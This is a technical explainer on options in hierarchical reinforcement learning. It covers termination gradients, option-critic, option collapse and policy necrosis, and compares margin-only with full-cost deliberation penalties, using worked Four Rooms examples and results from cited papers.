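# Deliberation Costs and Trained Commitment to Options in Reinforcement Learning

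## Options and how an agent learns when to stop one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Most agents make a new decision at every time step. Hierarchical reinforcement learning lets them choose among longer units of behaviour. The best-known unit is the option, which consists of a sub-policy that can run for many steps and a rule for when it stops. Agents can learn both parts from reward, but the options they learn this way tend to stop almost immediately, so designers often penalize the agent each time an option stops. This penalty, called the deliberation cost, makes options last longer, but it can also cause an agent to continue an option after a better one becomes available.

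The main argument for long options is speed. In their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) argue that long options help an agent explore, trace a result back to the decision that caused it, and reuse skills on new tasks. They also acknowledge a tradeoff. An agent that runs a skill for many steps spends less computation on choosing, but it does worse if conditions change partway through and another choice would be better.

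### The Four Rooms grid

Four Rooms is the field's standard small test. It is a 13-by-13 grid whose inner walls form four rooms joined by four doorways. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) used a grid of this kind in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, the paper that founded the options framework. Later work mostly copies the version in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016). Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, count 104 free cells in that version. One is the goal, in the east doorway between the two right-hand rooms, and an episode can start in any of the other 103.

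The state is the cell the agent stands in, and the actions are the four moves up, down, left and right. One move in three fails, and the agent then lands in a random adjacent empty cell. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A problem in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action is a Markov decision process.

The agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is 0.99 in this version of the grid. Without discounting, an agent that wandered before finding the goal would score the same as one that walked straight there. The value of a state is the discounted sum the agent can expect from it. The shortest route from the upper-left corner to the goal takes 14 moves, so if no move ever failed, the corner would be worth 0.99¹³, or about 0.88. A value of 0.85 is about as good as certain arrival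 in 17 moves, and 0.80 is about as good as certain arrival in 23, so a gap of 0.05 amounts to about six moves of delay.

### What an option consists of

An option o is a triple (I, π, β). The initiation set I contains the states where the option may start. The sub-policy π gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs. The termination function β(s,o) gives the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives in state s.

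Sutton and colleagues built eight options for their grid by hand, two for each room. Each one takes the agent to one of the room's two doorways by a shortest path, with β equal to 0 inside the room and 1 outside it. A planner that uses single moves spreads accurate values outward from the goal by one cell per sweep. With the doorway options and a goal in a doorway, their planner had accurate values for every cell after two sweeps.

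A single action also fits the definition of an option. Its β equals 1 everywhere, so it always lasts exactly one step. A learned option can therefore become very similar to a single action if its β rises to 1.

An upper-level rule called the policy over options gives the probability of choosing each option in each state. Options usually run by call-and-return, in which the policy over options picks an option, the option's sub-policy chooses every action until the option stops, and the policy over options then picks again. Bacon and Precup (2018), in *Constructing Temporal Abstractions Autonomously in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to a program calling a function and waiting for it to return. They describe the stopping rule as a coin that the system tosses on entering each new state, with β as the probability of "stop".

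Suppose an episode starts with the agent in the upper-left corner. It has two options: North leads to the doorway between the two upper rooms, and East leads from there through the upper-right room to the goal. The policy over options picks North. North's sub-policy outputs "right", the move succeeds, and the agent tosses the coin for the new cell. If β is 0.05 in this room, the coin will probably come up "continue". Suppose it does, and North outputs "right" again. This time the move fails and the agent lands one cell lower than intended. North continues from there, because a sub-policy covers every cell it may encounter instead of following a fixed list of moves. In the doorway β is 0.95, the coin comes up "stop", and the policy over options picks East. Seven or more moves later, the agent enters the goal and receives a reward of 1, and the episode ends.

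The coin could also have come up "stop" in the middle of the first room. The policy over options would then have chosen again, quite possibly picking North again. That would count as a stop but not as a switch, which is a stop followed by a different option. An observer who watched only the agent's moves could not tell that the option had stopped.

If β has the same value in every cell, an option lasts 1/β steps on average. At 0.05 that is twenty steps, and at 0.5 it is two.

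### The value of going on and the value of choosing again

A learning rule for β has to compare two prospects on arrival in a state. The first is the option value, Q(s,o), the expected discounted return from state s if option o is running. The second is the reselection value, V(s), the expected discounted return if the policy over options chooses afresh. Writing μ(o|s) for the probability that it chooses o,

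V(s) = Σₒ μ(o|s) Q(s,o).

The difference is the option advantage, A(s,o) = Q(s,o) − V(s), the gain from continuing option o instead of choosing afresh.

V(s) is an average over the choices the agent would actually make, including occasional bad ones. Suppose two options are worth 0.80 and 0.853 in some cell. The policy over options takes the better one nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random from both, a common way to keep an agent exploring. It therefore chooses the better option 95% of the time, and V comes to 0.85. The worse option has an advantage of −0.05, and the better one has only about +0.003. Some writers, including Liu and Jing, simplify further and let V stand for the value of the best option. Liu and Jing note that the advantage can then never be positive.

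Now suppose the agent arrives in s′ with option o running. With probability 1 − β it carries on, which is worth Q, and with probability β it stops and chooses again, which is worth V. The value on arrival is therefore

U(s′,o) = (1 − β(s′,o)) Q(s′,o) + β(s′,o) V(s′).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in β gives a shorter form, which Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, prefer because it brings the advantage into view:

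U(s′,o) = Q(s′,o) − β(s′,o) A(s′,o).

With Q and V held fixed, the value on arrival is a straight line in β with slope −A. To earn more reward, the agent should therefore raise β when the advantage A is negative and lower it when A is positive.

Two complications stand between this and a usable rule. The agent does not set β directly but through adjustable parameters, written ϑ, so the chain rule brings in a factor ∂β/∂ϑ, the change in β for a small change in the parameters. And a change to β in one cell alters more than the value of arriving there, since it also alters the value of every earlier cell from which the agent might reach that one with the same option running. The second point looks worse than it is. The option value obeys

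Q(s,o) = Σₐ π(a|s,o) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) U(s′,o) ],

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The derivative of Q thus contains the derivative of U one step later, which contains derivatives of Q and V at that step, and so on down the trajectory. Every arrival along the way contributes the same kind of local term, −(∂β/∂ϑ)A, and each later step adds a factor γ. Summing them gives the termination gradient theorem, which Bacon and colleagues proved:

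gradient of the return = −Σ d(s′,o) · ∂β(s′,o)/∂ϑ · A(s′,o).

The sum runs over all pairs of state and option, and d(s′,o) is the discounted frequency with which the agent arrives in s′ with o running. An agent that learns from its own experience need not compute d, because it meets each pair about as often as its behaviour produces it. (Strictly, it would also have to discount the later arrivals. Bacon and colleagues leave that correction out, on the ground that the unbiased version needs too much data.)

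They note that the gradient resembles interruption, an older method that stops a running option outright once its value drops below V, whereas the gradient only makes stopping more likely. The theorem is still used well beyond grid environments. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies the framework to networks made up of many specialised sub-networks. It likewise explains that the update lowers β when a running option's value exceeds the expected value of a new choice, so the option lasts longer.

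### Option-critic, line by line

Before this result, most methods for finding options began with subgoals. A designer or a search procedure picked out useful states, such as doorways, and the agent then learned a sub-policy to reach each one. Bacon and colleagues observe that learning the policy for a subgoal can, in the worst case, take as much work as solving the whole task. Their option-critic method needs no subgoals or extra rewards. The designer sets the number of options, and the agent learns the sub-policies, the termination functions and the policy over options together from the task reward.

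The name comes from actor-critic methods, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how good they are. Here the actor consists of the sub-policies, termination functions and policy over options, and the critic estimates the values. The simplest version keeps a table entry for every cell, and its loop runs as follows.

1. At the start of an episode the policy over options picks an option o for the starting cell s. It mostly takes the option with the highest Q and sometimes picks at random.
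2. The agent draws an action a from the sub-policy of o, takes it, and observes the reward r and the next cell s′.
3. The critic computes its error. Let Q′(s,o,a) be its current estimate for taking action a in s while o is running. The error is δ = r + γ[(1 − β(s′,o)) Q(s′,o) + β(s′,o) maxₒ′ Q(s′,o′)] − Q′(s,o,a). The square bracket is the value on arrival, with the best option's value standing in for V. If s′ is the goal, nothing follows it and the bracket drops out.
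4. The critic adds a fraction of δ to Q′(s,o,a).
5. The agent adjusts the sub-policy of o. It shifts the parameters by a step proportional to Q′(s,o,a), in the direction that makes action a more probable in s.
6. The agent adjusts the termination function: ϑ ← ϑ − α · ∂β(s′,o)/∂ϑ · (Q(s′,o) − V(s′)), where α is the step size. This is the theorem, applied to the one arrival that has just taken place.
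7. The agent tosses the coin for s′. If the option stops, the policy over options picks again; if not, o keeps running. Then s′ becomes the current cell and the loop returns to line 2, until the agent reaches the goal.

The policy over options has no update of its own; it improves because the values in line 4 improve. Line 6 runs on every step, whether or not the option stops there, so a cell's β can change many times between stops. Bacon and colleagues let the critic learn faster than the rest, which makes sense because the updates in lines 5 and 6 depend on the accuracy of its estimates. Liu and Jing report that the grid experiments used a step size of 0.5 for the critic and 0.25 for both the sub-policies and the termination functions.

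In Four Rooms, with four or eight options, the learned β was higher near the doorways, roughly where Sutton and colleagues had put their stopping points by hand. When Bacon and colleagues moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, the option-critic agent recovered faster, averaged over 350 runs, than two agents that learned with single actions only. Liu and Jing prove that a stopping rule trained purely on return is either redundant or liable to do harm, which is evidence against crediting the learned stopping rule for the faster recovery.

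### One update in numbers

In a cell s′ where the running option has Q = 0.80 and the reselection value is V = 0.85, the advantage is −0.05, so staying with this option lowers the expected return by about as much as six extra moves would.

Bacon and colleagues computed β with a sigmoid, the S-shaped function β = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and started all weights w at zero. Every β therefore begins at 0.5. The slope of the sigmoid is β(1 − β), which is 0.25 at that point. With a step size of 0.25, line 6 gives

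w ← 0 − 0.25 × 0.25 × (−0.05) = 0.003125,

and β rises from 0.5 to about 0.5008. The value on arrival, 0.80 + 0.05β, goes up from 0.825 by a few hundred-thousandths.

That is a very small step, but it has the same sign on every visit. If the two values stayed the same, β would reach 0.9 after a little over a thousand visits to this cell with this option running. β rises more slowly as it nears 1, because the sigmoid flattens out there.

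The better option from the earlier example is worth 0.853 in the same cell. Its advantage is about +0.003, so its β falls, by roughly a nineteenth as much per visit as the worse option's β rises. The better option may well run more often, in which case these small decreases add up. But its advantage is positive only because the policy over options sometimes explores by picking the worse option. Without this exploration, V rises to 0.853, the advantage drops to zero, and the better option's β stops changing.

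### Why reward alone does not keep options long

This asymmetry is general. Stopping an option helps when a better one is available and loses almost nothing when the current one is already the best, because the policy over options can immediately pick it again without penalty. If the values are accurate, continuing can earn more task reward only by avoiding an exploratory choice of a worse option.

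In a Markov decision process, an agent can maximise reward by choosing one action at a time based on the current state. Sutton and colleagues wrote when they introduced options that "one can ultimately do just as well with primitive actions". Klissarov and colleagues repeated the point a quarter of a century later and added that a fixed set of options can rule out the best behaviour. An agent whose options all stop after one step therefore loses nothing that the reward measures.

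In Bacon and colleagues' experiments on Atari video games, the termination gradient tended to shorten options as training went on. They described this as expected, for the reason just given, and countered it by adding a small constant, 0.01, to the advantage in line 6. This was a first version of what later work calls the margin. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) starts from the same problem, that learning when to stop from the task reward does not guarantee options that last.

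Bacon (2018) concedes in his doctoral thesis, *Temporal Representation Learning*, that option-critic provides tools for optimising options but does not fully answer what makes an option good. He proposes that good options let an agent learn and reason quickly when time and computation are limited. The discounted return on Four Rooms includes neither limit, and choosing again carries no penalty there, so a designer who cares about these limits has to add them to the objective.

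## Checking whether options have collapsed and whether that does harm

Option collapse happens when learned options drift towards stopping after every step. A designer who suspects it needs to check whether the options have become that short and whether the agent performs worse as a result. The second check is easy to skip because one-step options look like a failure even when the agent scores well. Liu and Jing complain that earlier work treated collapse as a nuisance to work around, and their experiments suggest that it often does the agent little or no harm.

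### What to measure

Four figures describe how an agent uses its options: stops per episode, switches per episode, the mean number of steps an option runs before it stops, and each option's share of the steps. They can disagree sharply. Take the 14-move walk from the upper-left corner of Four Rooms to the goal, with the options North and East and no failed moves. The agent enters 13 cells before the goal, so it tosses the stopping coin 13 times. If both sub-policies have learned the right moves along this route, the agent could cover it in any of these ways:

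| How the agent runs its options | Stops | Switches | Mean duration | Mean run of one option | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North for 7 moves, then East for 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 50% |
| The same, but stopping in every cell | 13 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 50% |
| North and East in alternation | 13 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| East throughout, never stopping | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0% |
| East throughout, stopping in every cell | 13 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 0% |

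An agent that stops its option in every cell but usually picks the same one again has a stop rate of 100% and only one switch. Its options have collapsed, yet a map coloured by the running option would look the same as one for an agent that holds each option for seven moves. Harb and colleagues print such maps for the Atari game Amidar and note that the long single-colour stretches come from options that continued, rather than from the same option being picked again.

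Ammoura and colleagues report stops and switches separately for a plain option-critic agent with four options in Four Rooms. After 5,000 training episodes, its average episode took 26.56 steps, with 17.11 stops and 7.41 switches. More than half of the stops therefore led straight back to the same option. Options lasted 1.46 steps on average, which is close to full collapse. But the agent changed option only about once every three steps, so counting only switches would have made the options seem about twice as long as they were.

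Published figures for "option length" need the same care. Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, count the steps until an option stops and a different one starts, which matches the fifth column of the table above, not the fourth. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* also counts a switch only when the option changes. Its option is the set of sub-networks, or experts, that a layer of a language model may use. In three open models not trained to keep the same experts, this set changed at 94% to 100% of the words or word fragments they produced.

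Each option's share of use shows whether the agent has the opposite problem, relying on a single option. Klissarov and colleagues note that option-critic training sometimes ends with one option running for every episode, and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this and constant switching as the two ways option learning fails. Johnson and Weitzenfeld point out that either failure leaves an ordinary agent without a hierarchy. An agent that uses only East has an excellent mean duration if it never stops. If it stops in every cell, its mean duration suggests plain collapse, and a designer might respond with a penalty on stopping, which would make East run longer but wouldn't give the agent a second skill.

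Options that last a long time can also perform poorly. Ammoura and colleagues trained one agent with a penalty that depended on how long the option had run. It held its options for 27.28 steps on average and ended them only 1.55 times per episode, but it needed 68.67 steps to reach the goal, more than twice as many as the nearly collapsed agent.

### Why options collapse

Part of the cause is the termination update, which lowers β only when the option advantage A is positive. If V is the value of the best option, A is zero for that option and negative for every other, so the update can only raise β or leave it unchanged.

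If value estimates were exact, this ratchet would raise β only for options that really are worse, and the best option's β would stay where it started. With noisy estimates, it can raise β for every option. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) observes that during learning another option often appears to have the better value, and that this "can be simply due to noise in value estimation". Suppose two options are both worth exactly 0.80 in some cell, but noise makes each look 0.02 better than the other on half of the visits. The running option's β rises when that option looks worse and stays the same when it looks better. With the step size from the earlier example, β would climb from 0.5 to 0.9 in about 5,300 visits.

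Using an average for V hardly helps, because the downward steps are then only about one nineteenth the size of the upward ones, as in the earlier example.

Collapse can also be the right solution to the problem the designer set. In *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy*, Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2017) prove that if the options' sub-policies are fixed and the policy over options always takes the best one, raising β anywhere never lowers the value of the solution. They illustrate this with a grid that has small penalties along its borders and four options, each of which runs in one direction until it hits a border. An agent that lets every option finish can reach the goal corner in the fewest moves, but it incurs penalties on the way. To avoid them, it has to stop the options before they reach a border.

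The theorem concerns the final solution. While the agent is learning, each extra decision is another chance to make a mistake, so Harutyunyan and colleagues expect a tradeoff in harder tasks. They found one in Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles into a hole. Their agent followed long options while it learned values for shorter ones. Intermediate stopping probabilities gave the best results over training as a whole, but stopping at every step did slightly better at the end.

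### What a stopping rule trained on return can achieve

Liu and Jing describe the end point of the termination update as a rule that continues the option (β = 0) if Q(s,o) is greater than V(s) and stops it (β = 1) otherwise. The rule's effect then depends on whether it uses the same values as the policy over options.

Their Proposition 1 covers the case where V(s) is the largest of the option values that the policy over options itself uses. No option's value can then exceed V(s), so the test stops the option at every step, and the agent behaves exactly like one with β fixed at 1. This does not apply exactly to training, because the rule stops an option on a tie but the gradient there is zero, so the β of the best option stays wherever noise has left it.

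Theorem 2 covers the case where the policy over options explores and the test does not. It measures performance by regret, the expected reward an agent loses compared with making the best choice from the start. The average loss per step shrinks towards zero if regret grows like the logarithm of the number of steps T, but not if it grows in proportion to T.

The proof uses a problem with one state, which the agent never leaves, and two options with two actions each. Both actions of option G give a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. Both actions of option B always give a reward of 1/2, so G is better by 1/4 per step on average. To explore, the policy over options scores each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus, √(2 ln t / n), where t is the step number and n is how often the agent has tried that action. It then picks the option that contains the highest-scoring action.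 The stopping test uses the average rewards without the bonus.

The agent first tries each of G's two actions once, then each of B's two, so B is running when the test takes effect. With probability 1/16, both of G's actions give a reward of 0. The estimates are then 0 for G and 1/2 for B, and the run continues as follows.

1. At steps 5 and 6, B's actions have the highest scores, so B runs.
2. By step 7, the agent has tried each of B's actions twice, and their scores have fallen to 0.5 + √(2 ln 7 / 2), or about 1.90. G's actions have had one try each and score √(2 ln 7), about 1.97. The policy over options now picks G.
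3. The test compares the running option's average, 1/2, with G's average, 0. Continuing looks better, so β is 0 and B keeps running.
4. G gets no new tries, so its average stays at 0. Its bonus keeps growing and the policy over options picks it at every later step, but the test blocks the choice every time.

In one run out of sixteen, the agent loses 1/4 per step forever, so its expected regret is at least (T − 2)/64. An agent that always stops would follow the policy over options to G at step 7 and soon discover G's true value. Liu and Jing bound its regret on the same problem by 64 ln T plus about 2. After a million steps, the agent with the learned rule has lost at least 15,600 on average, and the always-stop agent at most about 890. The first bound exceeds the second only after around 44,000 steps, so the theorem doesn't show which agent does better in shorter runs.

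This result seems to conflict with an older proof by Sutton, Precup and Singh that interrupting an option whenever choosing again is worth more can only improve behaviour. But their proof assumes exact values and a fixed policy over options. In the example, the value of G is wrong, and the test blocks the tries that would correct it. Starting a new episode does not necessarily solve the problem either. Liu and Jing construct a two-step task in which every episode passes through the bad option first, and the regret is still linear.

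Blocking exploration can also help. In another of their examples, G always gives a reward of 1, B always gives 0, and G is running when the test takes effect. The learned rule stays with G and loses no further reward, while the always-stop agent returns to B by step 11 and occasionally after that. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee for the learned rule, but it doesn't show that the rule usually does worse. Option-critic in Four Rooms also explores by occasional random picks instead of a bonus, and its β changes gradually. Experiments are needed to measure how much the blocking matters there.

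### The always-stop control

Liu and Jing trained pairs of option-critic agents that differed only in the stopping rule, β. One agent learned β in the usual way, while the other had β fixed at 1, so every option ended after one move and the policy over options chose again. They ran 350 random seeds per setting, for 1,000 episodes each, under five movement-noise conditions that ranged from no noise to frequent jumps into random cells.

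They did this for two versions of the task. The original, sparse-reward version gives a reward of 1 at the goal. In the constant-cost version, every move carries a penalty of 1, so the best policy is the shortest path.

| Number of options | Sparse reward: steps with learned stopping, relative to always-stop | Constant cost: steps, learned stopping | Constant cost: steps, always-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
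| 1 | – | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 11.6% to 23.8% fewer | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 0.9% fewer to 5.0% more | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 11.1% to 37.0% more | 117.4 | 122.5 |

In the sparse-reward task, learned stopping won under all five kinds of noise with two options and lost under all five with eight. Liu and Jing attribute the reversal to blocked exploration, because there is little to block with two options but a lot with eight. The pattern fits that account, but the wins with two options are hard to reconcile with their summary that a rule trained on return has "no room in which to help". The rule did help there, with gains of up to 23.8% and confidence intervals that exclude zero, even if those gains disappear when the designer adds options.

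The constant-cost results are easier to interpret because Liu and Jing froze each agent after training, switched off random moves inside the options, and calculated the expected number of steps exactly, up to a limit of 1,000. Going from one option to eight cut the number of steps about eightfold for both agents, and the difference between the agents was indistinguishable from zero throughout. The sparse-reward figures come from the last 100 training episodes, when the agents were still exploring. Some of the loss with eight options may therefore reflect how the agents behaved during training more than what they had learned, though the two tasks also differ in their rewards.

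The results were inconclusive in versions with neural networks and continuous positions. With eight options, learned stopping took 29.0% fewer steps in one environment and 16.4% more in the other, and the confidence intervals for both differences included zero.

Ammoura and colleagues trained an agent with the same step sizes as Liu and Jing, and it held its options for only 1.46 steps. If Liu and Jing's learned options were about as short, their experiment compared a nearly collapsed agent with a fully collapsed one. The experiment is good evidence that the learned stopping rule does not explain why more options help, but much weaker evidence on whether options that lasted ten or twenty steps would help.

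Johnson and Weitzenfeld independently ran a similar control with a simulated robot in a four-room maze. The agent with learned stopping settled on its best path after about 118,490 steps, while the agent that always stopped needed about 172,864. Their paths were about equally long, at 31.5 and 31.8 moves. Collapse seems to have slowed learning here without making the final path worse.

In another of their experiments, however, the agent whose options collapsed learned fastest. They varied the size of a penalty on stopping an option. With no penalty, the agent changed to a different option every 1.033 steps on average, learned in 91,826 steps, and found a path of 31.4 moves. With the usual penalty of 0.01, options ran for 4.96 steps and learning took 112,610 steps.

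Random variation may explain much of why the two experiments are hard to reconcile. Across the paper's four experiments, apparently the same option-critic configuration took between 112,610 and 175,056 steps to learn in the same maze, a wider spread than the gap between learned stopping and always stopping. The safest reading is that collapse did no visible harm to the final path, and that its effect on learning speed in this maze is uncertain.

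### Policy necrosis

If one-step options bring the same eightfold improvement, something other than option length must cause it. Liu and Jing trace it to a fault in the sub-policies.

Each sub-policy keeps a score for every move and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax function, whose temperature controls how strongly it favours the highest score. Option-critic's Four Rooms experiments used a temperature of 0.001 and a step size of 0.25, so each update multiplies a move's estimated advantage by 250 before it affects the probabilities. If four moves start out equally likely, an advantage of 0.008, about the value lost through one move of delay, is enough to lift the sampled move's probability above 0.7 in one update. An advantage of 0.032 lifts it past 0.999.

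After that the agent almost never tries another move in that cell, and the updates for the chosen move shrink to almost nothing. The estimates that trigger this come from a critic that has barely begun to learn, so the choice of move is close to arbitrary. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis. An option is necrotic in a cell if its sub-policy has settled on a move that no optimal policy would make there. They can test for this exactly in Four Rooms because the grid is small enough to list every optimal move in every cell.

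To check the explanation, they trained agents on the sparse-reward task for 500 episodes, then made two copies of each agent and continued training both. One copy went on as before, and the other made a random move 10% of the time under the same learning rule. They then tested both copies without random moves. With a single option, the unchanged copy needed 306.7 steps to reach the goal and the exploring copy needed 55.4, and exploration helped on all 350 seeds. Most of the improvement came within ten episodes of the split, by which point the exploring copy needed 156.1 steps.

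Exploration helped less as the number of options grew. One option with exploration did as well as eight without it. With two options, exploration cut the steps from 152.9 to 67.2, and with four, from 79.1 to 69.3. With eight, it raised them slightly, from 56.4 to 60.4.

Adding options evidently compensates for necrosis without reducing it. In the constant-cost task with the most frequent random jumps, a typical option was necrotic in about 59% of cells, whether the agent had one option or eight. But the share of cells in which every option was necrotic fell from 59% with one option to 3.9% with eight. With eight options, at least one has learned a good move in nearly every cell, and the policy over options can learn to pick it. However, in 42.7% of cells the policy chose a necrotic option although a sound one was available.

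The same fix worked in the neural versions. With one option and no added exploration, the agents averaged 977 and 970 steps in the two environments, close to the limit of 1,000. Random moves cut these averages to 299 and 250, and a bonus for keeping the sub-policy varied cut them to 207 and 156.

### Running the control before adding a penalty

A designer who sees collapsed options can therefore begin by training the same agent with β fixed at 1, on the same random seeds, and comparing the two agents with exploration switched off. This requires changing one line of code and training a second time. If an agent with several options beats an agent with one, the designer should also train a single-option agent that makes some random moves, because the extra options may only be compensating for necrosis.

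If the always-stop agent scores clearly worse, the learned stopping rule is helping and is worth protecting. If the two agents score the same, either holding options longer doesn't help on this task or the learned options were too short to make a difference. A third agent with β fixed at a low value, such as 0.1, would hold each option for about ten steps and show whether length itself helps. If it does not, only a cost that the task reward leaves out could justify a penalty.

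In *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, switching can have a real cost because the system may have to load new experts into fast memory, which delays the model's output. Stopping and re-picking the same experts loads nothing, so the relevant measure in that system is the number of switches. Harb and colleagues instead use a deliberation cost to represent the computation needed to choose an option, for example when the agent has to run a simulator first. This cost applies every time an option stops, even if the agent then picks the same option again.

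Liu and Jing's proofs apply only to stopping rules trained on return, so they don't cover adding a deliberation cost or training options to end in predictable places, both of which change what the agent maximises. Liu and Jing call both methods "stopgaps" because they keep β below 1 without removing what pushes it up, but they leave open whether either can be proved to help.

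## Where the penalty for stopping enters the learning rule

A designer can penalise stopping by adding a constant to the termination update or a penalty to the reward. The constant makes training slower to favour stopping but does not change the value estimates. The reward penalty also changes the values the agent uses to learn its actions and pick its options. The two methods are easy to confuse because they give almost the same formula for β, but they can lead to opposite decisions about when to drop an option.

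### A constant in the termination update

With the constant ξ = 0.01 that Bacon and colleagues added in their Atari experiments, line 6 of the option-critic loop became

ϑ ← ϑ − α · ∂β(s′,o)/∂ϑ · (Q(s′,o) − V(s′) + ξ).

The rest of the loop stayed the same, with the critic estimating the task reward and the policy over options choosing by those estimates. But training now favoured stopping an option only when its value was more than 0.01 below the reselection value. *Time-regularised interruption*, an earlier planning method, used a similar constant.

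In the Four Rooms example, a margin of 0.01 is worth slightly more than one move of delay. The option with an advantage of −0.05 is well outside that margin, so its β still rises, but at four-fifths of the previous speed. The margin matters more for the best option. If V is that option's own value, the original update never lowers its β, but the margin adds 0.01 to the advantage on every visit, so β falls.

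The margin also counteracts noise. In the earlier example of two equally good options, noise produced an average apparent shortfall of 0.01, so a margin of 0.01 would cancel the upward drift in β. A margin of 0.02 would reverse it, and β would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 in about 5,300 visits.

*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes the constant as how much better another option should be before it replaces the current one. That describes a margin well but doesn't explain how to choose its size, which requires an objective for the penalty.

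### A cost in the reward

The shortest derivation comes from Harb, Bacon and Precup, in *Asynchronous Advantage Option-Critic with Deliberation Cost*. Suppose each stop costs η. Stopping and choosing again is then worth V − η instead of V, and the value on arrival becomes

U(s′,o) = (1 − β)Q + β(V − η) = Q − β(A + η).

The slope in β is now −(A + η), the same form as the update with the margin. They call this surprising because they set out to change the reward and arrived at the older formula.

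Harb and colleagues later derived the rule from a limit on how much the agent may deliberate. Their argument has five steps.

1. Let D(s,o) be the expected discounted amount of deliberation from state s with option o running, and let α(s,o) be the probability that an episode starts there. The aim is to maximise Σ α(s,o) Q(s,o) subject to Σ α(s,o) D(s,o) ≤ k, where k is the limit.

2. Solving this directly requires linear programming, which is expensive and does not suit an agent that learns without a model of its environment. They therefore use the Lagrangian form, which replaces the limit with a price: maximise Σ α(s,o) [Q(s,o) − ηD(s,o)]. A full Lagrangian method would adjust η until deliberation met the limit. Harb and colleagues keep η fixed, so k disappears, and the designer sets a price and accepts whatever amount of deliberation results.

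3. On arrival in s′ the option stops with probability β(s′,o), so the expected number of stops there is β. They set the immediate cost to c(s′,o) = γβ(s′,o). The factor γ is for convenience, and it dates the cost to the arrival, one step after the action. They call this a switching cost, although it applies to every stop.

4. Q and D are both discounted sums along the same trajectories. Their combination, Q − ηD, is therefore the value function of a single problem whose reward is the task reward minus ηc. With a superscript c for values in this problem, substituting the cost gives

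 Qᶜ(s,o) = Σₐ π(a|s,o) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) ( Qᶜ(s′,o) − β(s′,o)(Aᶜ(s′,o) + η) ) ].

5. This is the original equation for the option value with Aᶜ + η in place of A. Following the derivatives down the trajectory as before gives

 gradient = −Σ d(s′,o) · ∂β(s′,o)/∂ϑ · (Aᶜ(s′,o) + η).

Training therefore lowers β where Aᶜ is above −η and raises it where Aᶜ is below −η. This rule differs from Bacon and colleagues' margin because Aᶜ compares values that already include the cost of later stops.

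Implementing this in the one-step option-critic loop takes two changes. In line 3, the critic's target uses maxₒ′ Q(s′,o′) − η in place of maxₒ′ Q(s′,o′). In line 6, the update uses A + η in place of A, with both values taken from that critic. Changing only line 6 adds the margin to the update but leaves the cost out of the critic's target.

### How far ahead the agent counts the cost

Harb and colleagues connect the two versions by giving deliberation its own discount factor. They write it λ in the preprint and τ in the published version. The expected cost then obeys

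D(s,o) = Σₐ π(a|s,o) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ c(s′,o) + λ( (1 − β(s′,o)) D(s′,o) + β(s′,o) Σₒ′ μ(o′|s′) D(s′,o′) ) ].

When λ = γ, the agent discounts costs and rewards equally, which gives the gradient in step 5. Under this full-cost rule, the agent maximises task reward minus the discounted cost of all future stops.

When λ = 0, every term after c(s′,o) is zero. The derivative of the remaining cost is γ · ∂β/∂ϑ, and adding it to the ordinary termination gradient gives an update with A + η, where A is the task advantage. This is the margin-only rule with η in place of ξ.

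When λ = 0, every later cost is multiplied by zero, so the objective penalises only a stop on the first arrival after the start of an episode. The update, however, adds η on every arrival, so it is not the exact gradient of that objective. It penalises each stop as it occurs but ignores how a change in β affects the number of later stops. Harb and colleagues acknowledge that such an evaluation "lacks foresight".

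Values of λ between 0 and γ need a separate critic for D, because costs and rewards with different discounts do not combine into one value function. Harb and colleagues recommend matching λ to what the system can represent, since costs further ahead are harder to predict. Their experiments use only λ = 0 and λ = γ.

#### Effects on the critic

In the 14-move walk from the corner of Four Rooms, with η = 0.02 and no failed moves, the corner is worth 0.88 under the margin-only rule whether the agent stops once or in every cell, because the moves are the same. Under the full-cost rule, the corner is worth 0.86 if the agent stops only in the doorway and 0.64 if it stops in all 13 cells before the goal.

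Those lower values teach the policy over options to prefer options that will need fewer stops. They also change the sub-policies. In the update that Ammoura and colleagues give for these, the value of each action includes the penalty for stopping later. A sub-policy could therefore learn to avoid a cell where its option tends to stop, as long as the detour loses less reward than the stopping penalty.

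Under the margin-only rule, the penalty directly affects only β. Values can still change, because an option that runs longer may earn a different return, but they remain estimates of task reward. An evaluator can therefore read an A of −0.03 as the critic's estimate that the agent will lose 0.03 of task reward by continuing. Under the full-cost rule, the evaluator would need a second critic trained without the cost to get this estimate.

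#### Effects on dropping an option

The two rules agree when both the running option and its replacement can finish the task without another stop. They can disagree when either will have to stop again. In the following cases, η = 0.02, the reselection value on the task is 0.85, moves never fail, and the policy over options always picks the best option.

| Situation | A | Aᶜ | Margin-only rule | Full-cost rule |
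|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running option reaches the goal two moves late; neither option stops again | −0.017 | −0.017 | Continue | Continue |
| The running option takes one step away from the goal and then stops; its replacement goes straight there | −0.017 | −0.037 | Continue | Stop |
| The running option reaches the goal about six moves late; its replacement would stop twice more | −0.05 | −0.011 | Stop | Continue |

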